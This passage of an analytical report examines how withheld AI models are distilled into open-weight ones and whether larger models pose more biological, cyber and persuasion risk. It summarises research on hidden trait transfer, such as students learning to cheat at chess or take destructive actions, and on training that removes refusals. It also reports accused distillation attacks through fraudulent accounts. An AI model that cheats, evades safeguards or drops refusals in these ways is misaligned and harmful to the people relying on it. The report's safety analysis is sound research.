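Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. A likely reason is that a reward grades a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, while the teacher gives feedback on every token. But the 1,800 hours for distillation don't include training the teacher, and Alibaba had already trained its large models with reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore saves GPU hours on each additional student, but only for a developer that already has a teacher.

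The teacher's share of the time in this phase can be small. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an average of 868 seconds per training step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher, and only 20% more with three fixed models, including one of 8 billion parameters. Generating the student's answers takes most of the time, because a model writes one token at a time but can score a finished text in a single pass. A teacher with hundreds of billions of parameters would take a larger share.

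Alibaba published the weights of both Qwen3 teachers, so anyone with enough hardware could use them. The procedure would work the same way with a withheld teacher.

### Muse Glimmer: probabilities, transcripts and rewards

Meta used nearly all of these methods for Muse Glimmer, whose teacher, Muse Spark, was still closed at the time. Meta published a technical report on the training in late October.

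**Learning to predict text.** During the first stage of Muse Spark's training, Meta recorded the model's 256 highest logits at each position. Glimmer trained only on these logits for the first 95% of its own first stage and only on the real next tokens for the last 5%, so λ in the general loss was 1 and then dropped to 0. Meta says the last 5% was meant to correct the bias from storing only the top tokens. It contrasts this switch with Llama 4, where it mixed the two kinds of target continuously.

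The report doesn't give the total training compute, but it allows a rough estimate. Meta's test runs for a dense design used 550 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 30-billion-parameter model would train on about 16 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Muse Spark had 42 billion active parameters, as the open version does, running it again over the same text would have increased the compute by nearly half. Recording the logits in advance avoided most of that increase but required about 25 petabytes of storage.

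**Adding reasoning and longer texts.** Meta next trained Glimmer on a mix of real and synthetic data, including worked solutions to problems. It then raised the model's text limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added examples of a model using tools. In this last part, Meta used only hard labels because the teacher's probabilities were less reliable on such long and unusual material.

Meta trained Glimmer to imitate its teacher, Muse Spark, using transcripts of tasks Muse Spark had attempted during its own reinforcement learning. Meta chose transcripts with high rewards, preferring those from later in training, when Muse Spark was better. It removed the scores and other traces of the training system from them. It also left out any transcript that revealed which model had written it, so that Glimmer wouldn't learn to call itself Muse Spark.

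Meta also built simulated lives for invented users, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, calendar entries and documents. It used them to generate tasks and examples of a model carrying them out. To teach discretion about private information, Meta gave Muse Spark detailed instructions on what it could share, recorded how it behaved, and then deleted the instructions from the transcript, so Glimmer learned to behave as if it had received them. Meta discarded attempts that failed or contained invented facts, and did not train Glimmer on bad steps, such as faulty tool calls, in the rest.

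In the last stages of training, Glimmer generated its own answers and Muse Spark scored them token by token, a method called on-policy distillation. Meta also trained Glimmer with reinforcement learning on reasoning, tool use and human preferences. Meta found that adding on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning consistently improved the final results, and that the combination worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size. It gives no figures for either finding.

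The finished model scored 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, against 62.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 54.2 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. It did worse than the Qwen model at operating a computer desktop (65.9 against 75.6) and slightly worse than both on graduate-level science. These scores show that the whole recipe produced a competitive small model, but not how much Muse Spark contributed, because the three models also differ in data and design.

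### Why pay for a teacher that stays closed?

A full training run for Behemoth would have taken more than 20 times Maverick's training compute. Better small models alone would rarely justify that much compute. Suppose a teacher takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and distillation makes a student with 20 billion active parameters as good as an ordinary model with 30 billion. The student then uses 20 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes or generates. These savings would equal the teacher's training compute after 2,500 trillion tokens, or 2.5 million tokens for each of a billion users.

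A developer benefits less from lower running costs when the model is open, because many people run it on their own machines and the savings go to them. The developer saves only on running the model in its own products and on its own servers.

Distillation is much more economical if the company wants the teacher anyway, to sell or to run its own products, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Using the model as a teacher then requires only extra storage and computing, and the company can reuse one set of recorded probabilities for several students. A withheld teacher may therefore pay for itself through sales while also improving the models the company gives away.

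Behemoth never earned anything this way, and it failed as a product. It still improved Maverick, though perhaps not by enough to have justified training Behemoth.

A teacher can also help a small model learn things it would struggle to learn by itself. In reinforcement learning, a weak model that almost never solves a task gets almost no rewards to learn from. On-policy distillation gives the model useful feedback even when its answer is wrong. This may be why Alibaba and Meta found the method better than reinforcement learning alone for their small models.

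### What outsiders can copy

Someone with only API access to a model usually receives just text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many closed APIs don't provide the logits needed to train on probabilities. Some providers return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, far fewer than the 256 values per position that Google and Meta used.

An outsider could try to estimate the missing probabilities by sending the same text many times and counting how often each reply appears. Measuring the 0.090 for "bowl" to within about 0.01 would take about 800 replies for that position alone, which makes the method infeasible for trillions of positions. The outsider also can't use on-policy distillation, because the provider would have to return the closed model's probabilities for text that the outsider's student had written. And if the two models divide text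 into tokens differently, their lists of probabilities don't match up.

Codistillation is the hardest method to repeat. Even someone who later obtains the teacher's weights can no longer collect the probabilities during the teacher's training run, when doing so took almost no extra computation, and probably doesn't have the training data either.

Withholding a model's weights blocks the most informative kind of distillation, but outsiders can still train a student on the text the model produces. In 2025, DeepSeek trained students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on its R1 model's written reasoning, and Meta notes that they did substantially better than models of the same size trained from scratch. DeepSeek owned the teacher, but this method needed only the text R1 produced.

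A teacher's probabilities can carry abilities that its sampled words leave out, as *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows in an experiment with an artificial numerical task. A teacher that had learned the task answered unrelated prompts, and the researchers filtered out numbers and words connected with the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for these answers partly picked up the skill, with an average error of 3.73 against the teacher's 1.05. A student trained on the sampled words had an average error of 5.88, worse than if it had always guessed the average.

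Publishing a teacher's weights removes most of the barrier to outsiders distilling it. Anyone with enough hardware can now compute Muse Spark Open's full probabilities for any text and use them to train a student, as far as the licence allows. They still don't have Meta's recorded logits or the transcripts from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning, so they would have to pay to produce their own.

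## Which abilities and faults pass from the withheld model to the open one?

A developer that uses a withheld model to train an open one releases some of the withheld model's abilities. In the most detailed public comparison, the student models kept most of their teacher's skill at mathematics and coding but lost more of its factual knowledge. Students can also pick up habits that don't appear in the text they train on. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than Behemoth or Muse Spark.

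### How good a student can get

A team mostly at Apple measured how a teacher's quality affects its student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities. The researchers judged each model by its loss (cross-entropy) on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

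L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants the team estimated from its experiments. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

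With more parameters and data, the last bracket shrinks towards zero and the student approaches its teacher. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge teacher and a much smaller one with the same loss should produce equally good students.

The factor g grows as the teacher gets better, because a very good teacher is harder for a weak student to imitate. In an invented example, a teacher's loss improves from 2.4 to 2.2 while the student's distance from it grows from 0.2 to 0.3, so the student's loss still improves, from 2.6 to 2.5. If the teacher's loss then improves to 2.0 and the distance grows to 0.55, the student's loss rises to 2.55, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

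Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the same effect when they paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised its average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, one with 3.8 billion parameters by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. These are relative gains on an average score of about 40%, so even the largest is less than two percentage points, and some of the difference between teachers may be noise.

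Their results also support the idea that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. Three of their teachers were about equally good at predicting text: one with 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, one with 3.8 billion and 50 billion, and one with 8 billion and 30 billion. These teachers improved the student's predictions by 3.3%, 3.0% and 3.2%, respectively.

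Despite the capacity gap, a developer can still benefit from a very strong withheld model. In Google's Gemma 3 tests, the larger teacher was better in long training runs. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on three small open models, says that a stronger teacher did not give better students while they were learning to predict text, but did help in later training. Mistral therefore used its 24-billion-parameter Small 3.1 as the first teacher, then Medium 3, whose weights it had not published, as the teacher for fine-tuning. Some earlier studies found the gap in later training too, when students learned from a teacher's written reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts those findings but questions how much they matter in practice.

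Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough data and computing power, and that larger students need more computing power to reach that point. Judged by loss, then, a withheld teacher helps an open model improve sooner, but a developer could reach the same loss without the teacher by training for longer.

### Facts, reasoning and long tasks

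Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large differences between abilities. Mistral's report compares the base versions of the three Ministral models with Small 3.1, their teacher in the first stage.

| Test | Teacher (24 billion parameters) | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| NaturalQS (facts) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
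| MATH (mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MBPP (coding) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The smallest student has an eighth of the teacher's parameters. It kept 92% of the teacher's score on science and 88% on coding, but 75% and 64% on the two tests of facts. It scored higher than the teacher on written mathematics. Factual knowledge probably drops more because a model has to store each fact separately, while one method of solving equations works for many problems. On mathematics with images, however, the smallest student lost more than half of the teacher's score.

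The students can't have learned all their mathematical skill by copying a teacher that scored lower. They also trained on one to three trillion tokens. The teacher may have been stronger than the base version in the table, because Mistral found that post-trained teachers produced better students. Mistral made the first student by pruning the teacher, removing its less important layers and connections, and then pruned each student to make the next. The students therefore started with some of the teacher's weights as well as learning from its outputs.

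A poor memory for facts makes an open student somewhat less useful to someone planning an attack, who may need obscure technical details. But that person can give the student scientific papers or connect it to a search engine. The student then needs to reason about the material, and the table suggests that small models keep more of their ability to reason than of their memory for facts.

Much less is known about long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The loss is probably bigger on these than on short questions, because mistakes accumulate over the steps. If a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and its student 97%, the teacher completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time and the student about 22%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller.

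### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell the teacher, in its instructions, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
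3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. Other researchers have since transferred flattery, a preference for a language, and malicious personas.

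*Beyond Owls* extends this to more complicated traits, again with a teacher and student made from the same model. One teacher learned to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained on its answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was a man's. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

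*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also gain traits similar to the teacher's, and often gain one of these more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A developer that tests a student only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a related one.

### Does the student need to start as the same model?

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of GPT-4.1 but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point helps. If two models begin with identical weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction under certain conditions, whatever those outputs are about.

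Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more concrete explanation. They found that telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activity. The vector makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which random numbers it writes. A student model that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar vector, and so acquires the love of cats. The side effect depends on the particular model. Steering the model OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

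Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to start with identical weights. If it did, it would hardly matter for most open models, because a small open student has fewer weights than its large withheld teacher and so can't start with the same ones. They trained many students on number sequences, with varied settings, and counted how many showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a comparison group.

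| Teacher and student | Share of students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among them, in percentage points | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
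| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The increase is in the probability that the model names the animal. All five rows are well above chance, but the effect was usually small between models of different sizes. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after so much training on numbers that the student got worse at ordinary language, which a real developer would avoid.

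Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities through on-policy distillation, the method Alibaba and Meta used for their small models. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. It passed from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters into smaller ones, though the smallest, with 160 million, acquired little from teachers of up to 2.8 billion. The researchers had removed mentions of bears from the training text, but the teacher could still give the word "bear" a higher probability. In one test, when they also removed animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed from the 160-million model to the 410-million one. Much of the transfer between sizes may therefore be ordinary imitation that filtering the text doesn't prevent.

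Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions) as in training, but in only 12.9% without the prompt. The effect also disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA, but Tang and colleagues produced it by training a whole model with just 160 million parameters. Developers normally train all of a student's weights when they distil, so this disagreement matters for open models, and nobody has settled it for models of their size.

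### Unsafe habits and refusals

Several studies from 2026 tested whether students pick up faults that would worry a developer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained agents on an unsafe teacher's work after removing the unsafe content. The students became more likely to take destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, although they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. The largest models had 32 billion parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned teachers made students partly misaligned even after a filter had removed the bad outputs. The students misbehaved less often than their teachers, and those that learned from full probabilities were affected more than those that learned from text.

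Even a teacher with no obvious fault can affect how its students make decisions. *Imprinting* (2026) found that ordinary distillation, in which teachers supply correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions, shifted students' decisions when a practical goal conflicted with human welfare.

Some behaviour passes much less easily because it appears only in rare circumstances and so leaves few traces in ordinary text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teacher models had learned to refuse almost every request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more.

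The same may be true of a teacher's proper refusals. If a developer trains a student only on successful coding sessions, the student sees few refusals of dangerous requests and needs separate safety training. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that students may also inherit a teacher's weakened refusals from data that contains nothing harmful. For its risk tests, Meta kept a version of Muse Spark without refusals, and a developer with such a version would be wise not to use it as a teacher.

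The study of unsafe agents recommends testing how both teacher and student behave, because inspecting the training data doesn't reveal the problem. When the teacher is withheld, outsiders can freely test the open student but not the teacher, so they have to guess which faults to look for.

### Removing a dangerous ability before distillation

A developer may want its open model to learn everything from the withheld one except, say, how to make a virus more dangerous. It can try to suppress that knowledge through unlearning, training a model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. But anyone with the weights can usually restore the knowledge with a little fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation makes the removal much harder to undo.

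Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, and trained a new model with random weights to do the same. When they fine-tuned all of them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs, and the new model didn't acquire that knowledge because it learned only from outputs.

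A developer with a finished model has no perfect version to imitate, so the researchers next suppressed Korean with three standard unlearning methods and used the resulting models as teachers. Fresh students again relearned Korean much more slowly than the teachers did. The same happened with multiplication and division, though one unlearning method gave weaker results there.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

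damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The value α sets how much of the model's old weights is replaced with noise, from none at 0 to all at 1. A higher α makes the removed ability harder to restore, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as robust as a new one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing.

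The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, using a set of questions that stand in for dangerous biological and cyber knowledge. The model relearned the material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model.

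These experiments support suppressing the dangerous knowledge in the teacher first and then training a student from random weights. A developer could keep selling the original withheld model and use a suppressed copy only for teaching. Filtering the teacher's answers is probably less reliable, because in *Beyond Owls* students picked up abilities from filtered text when the teacher still had them.

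Current training methods make this order inconvenient. Pruning, as Mistral did it, gives the student some of the teacher's weights, which may still contain the knowledge. Meta collected probabilities from Behemoth and Muse Spark while they were still learning to predict text, before there was a finished model in which to suppress anything. To use a suppressed teacher, Meta would have to run it over the text again and lose the computation saved by recording early. The developer also has to keep dangerous material out of any real text the student trains on.

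Even then, the student can relearn the missing subject, though more slowly. Lee and colleagues mostly used students of the same size as their teachers. None of the studies here measured how much weapons knowledge passes from a leading withheld model to a small open one. A developer would have to measure this itself, with the kind of fine-tuning test that Meta's framework describes.

### Outsiders who train on a model's outputs

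Others can still collect a model's outputs when its weights are withheld. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its closed Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. According to Anthropic, the main targets included reasoning, coding and tool use, which suggests that the companies expected these abilities to pass through text alone. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company used it to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a longer dispute over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic also says that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's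 safeguards, which is plausible because someone collecting answers to copy a skill has little reason to collect refusals. None of this shows how much the three companies' models gained from Claude, because all three also trained on other data.

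## Are larger models more dangerous?

Within one family and generation, the largest model is usually the most capable, and so the most useful to someone who wants to do harm. Its advantage is large on tasks that require knowing many facts, smaller in mathematics and programming, and very small in some tests of persuasion. Parameter counts are a much poorer guide to capability across families, because data and methods also differ.

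Most published tests of dangerous capabilities compare models across families, because developers and governments focus on the strongest models. Google DeepMind made an early comparison within a family in 2024, when it tested the Nano, Pro and Ultra sizes of Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, the ability to spread without human help, and reasoning about themselves. It found some early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Such tests show little about the effect of size, because even the largest model fails most of the hard tasks.

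### Two sizes of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models allow a more informative comparison because OpenAI ran both on the same ordinary benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion total parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, but their active parameter counts are much closer, at 5.1 and 3.6 billion. Users can also choose how long each model reasons before it answers.

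| Test (without tools) | 120b, high effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 50.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 67.1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 57.6 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.0 | 10.8 | 22.8 |

At high effort, the two models are less than 2 points apart in mathematics and programming, but about 9 apart in science and 15 in medical conversations. Without internet access, the larger model correctly answered 16.8% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the smaller one 6.7%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on such questions to its size. Mistral's small Ministral models likewise lost more of their teacher model's factual knowledge than of its skill at written mathematics.

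Reasoning for longer made up for smaller size on some tests. The small model at high effort beat the large one at low effort in mathematics, programming and science, but still trailed it in medicine. Longer reasoning can help a model work out a proof, but not recall a fact it never stored. Tools can help with missing facts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the larger model's lead at high effort shrank from 4.0 points to 1.7 when both models could use tools.

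Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, almost ten times as many as the smaller one took. But the larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so each token should have taken only about 1.4 times as much computation. Unless the processors ran much less efficiently for the larger model, it also trained on several times as much text, which may account for some of its lead in factual knowledge.

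These scores suggest that withholding the larger model would limit an attacker's access to specialist knowledge more than to programming skill. They don't measure how much either model would help with a weapon, and OpenAI tested only the larger one for that.

### OpenAI's worst-case biology test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before publishing it. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but not build one from scratch.

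The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they found that such training could leave general ability intact. They then trained the model to use a web browser while working on biology questions. Some of the training material included laboratory protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

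The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the company's "high" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help further. The same parameters can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on who has retrained the model and what tools it can use.

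The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b with three larger open models: Qwen3 Thinking (about 235 billion total parameters), DeepSeek R1 (about 671 billion) and Kimi K2 (about one trillion). On a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory protocols, gpt-oss-120b beat all three by a statistically significant margin, even before the malicious training. On most of the other biology tests, at least one of the larger models did about as well as the original gpt-oss-120b. But the researchers did not retrain the larger models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

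OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b at the same time without putting it through this process. If the larger model stays below the threshold after malicious training, the smaller one very likely does too, since it did worse on nearly every ordinary benchmark. This shortcut is sensible for a company releasing both sizes, but it is much less useful to one that wants to publish only the small model, because it doesn't show how much danger withholding the large one would avoid.

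The answer also depends on the attacker. Zhang found that developers assessing the risks of open models often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could run either gpt-oss model. One with only an ordinary computer could run the smaller model, which needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, but would have to rent access to the larger one from a host that might notice what they were doing.

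### Biology tests across open models

Reflection, an American developer of open models, published a more recent comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested Beam and 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio. Kimi K3, the largest of the 13, has more than five times Beam's 501 billion parameters.

| Subject | Questions | Expert reference score | Kimi K3 | Beam | Highest score |
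|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced biological research | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 107 | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52.0% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | – | 61.0% | Beam, 61.0% |

Larger models seem to do better at general biology. Kimi K3 came first in the first two subjects, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, came second. But in virology, which is more closely related to the danger, GLM-5.2 did best, and it has 753 billion parameters. Kimi K3 only tied with Kimi K2.6, a much smaller model from Moonshot's previous generation.

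The small differences in score may be due to chance. With about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so GLM-5.2's six-point lead over Kimi K3 is weak evidence that it knows more virology. Reflection ran every model three times, which reduces the randomness in the answers but not the error from using so few questions.

All 13 models scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen questions, compared with 31% for the experts. They include Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. A very large model may score higher, but this small one already outscores the experts. A developer that publishes only its small models therefore can't assume they lack this kind of knowledge.

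High scores don't mean that a novice with Muse Glimmer could make a pathogen, because the questions test whether a model can identify correct statements about a laboratory problem, not whether a person can use the answers in a laboratory. The expert scores come from people who answered selected questions in their own fields. The scores in the table count refusals as wrong answers, so they would understate the knowledge of a model that refused often.

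### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's worst-case tests revealed less about cyberattacks than about biology. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking puzzles and then tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a multi-step attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The models mostly failed for general reasons, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands. Because both models scored zero, the network tests cannot show whether size makes a difference.

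Newer models do much better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 because they were candidates for the strongest open model in cybersecurity. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens.

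NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The model was tested in a simulation with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean it could break into a well-protected company.

Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, so the result is compatible with the idea that larger models are better attackers. But the models come from different companies and K3 is newer, which could also explain the result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading closed American models in a joint test by the two institutes, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. The sizes of those American models are secret, so they may or may not be larger than K3.

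An attacker can sometimes make up for a weaker model by trying more often. Suppose a large model finds a working attack in 10% of attempts and a small one in 2%, but ten attempts with the small model cost the same as one with the large model. If the ten attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In practice a model often repeats its mistakes, so the small model's advantage would be smaller.

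Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That may be practical for a well-funded attacker who is privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. A larger, more reliable model therefore matters most when an attacker gets only a few chances.

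In 2026 the security company AISLE claimed that small open models could recover much of the vulnerability analysis that Anthropic had presented as an achievement of its withheld Mythos model. If so, withholding a very large model would protect software less than it seems. Critics object that AISLE gave the small models the relevant code, while an attacker first has to find it in a much larger program.

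This difference in design matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a small model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The model would succeed every time if shown only the flawed function, but on the whole program it would also raise about 500 false alarms that someone has to investigate. AISLE's test supports the narrower claim that small models can understand some serious flaws, which would already help an attacker who has another way to narrow the search. It doesn't establish that small models could replace a frontier model for the whole task. AISLE also sells tools for finding flaws, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

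### Persuasion

In an experiment published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how a language model's size affects its political persuasiveness. They used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages about ten American political issues, and nearly 26,000 people took part. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but the gains diminished sharply, and the leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth their size.

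Much of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic. After the researchers adjusted for this, they no longer found a statistically significant relationship between size and persuasiveness. Once a model can reliably write a clear political message, making it larger seems to add little to its persuasiveness.

Writing a message is easier than holding a conversation, in which the model has to respond to a person's objections. Hackenburg and a larger team therefore had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with about 77,000 people. A tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. With persuasion training, an open model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as OpenAI's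 GPT-4o.

The most persuasive methods worked mainly by putting more factual claims into the conversation, and they also made those claims less accurate. A political campaign that wanted to mislead voters could apply this training to a small open model at modest cost, and withholding the largest model does little to prevent that. However, the experiments measured only political opinions, among people who had agreed to take part. A long fraud or an attempt to recruit someone for an attack may depend more on a model's general ability.

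### Refusals and risky behaviour

A smaller model can be more dangerous in ordinary use if it refuses less reliably. In difficult conversations about violent crime, the larger gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for gpt-oss-20b. When users tried to make the models say "access granted" against their standing instructions, the larger model resisted in 78% of cases and the smaller one in 64%. The smaller model did better on some other tests, such as keeping those instructions secret.

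Reflection compared two sizes more directly while developing Beam. It trained a 100-billion-parameter model and then a 501-billion-parameter version on the same safety examples, using the same method. The larger version refused harmless requests about half as often, but it also refused slightly fewer harmful ones. Greater size may therefore help a model judge which requests are legitimate without making it stricter overall.

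*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) measured how often 11 models showed strategic behaviour that the researchers considered risky. The rate was 11.9 percentage points lower for gpt-oss-120b than for gpt-oss-20b. The rates for Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 397 billion parameters differed by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

A change of generation had a much larger effect. The rate was 37 points lower for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model than for an older, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training probably explains more of this improvement than size, since the newer model was much smaller.

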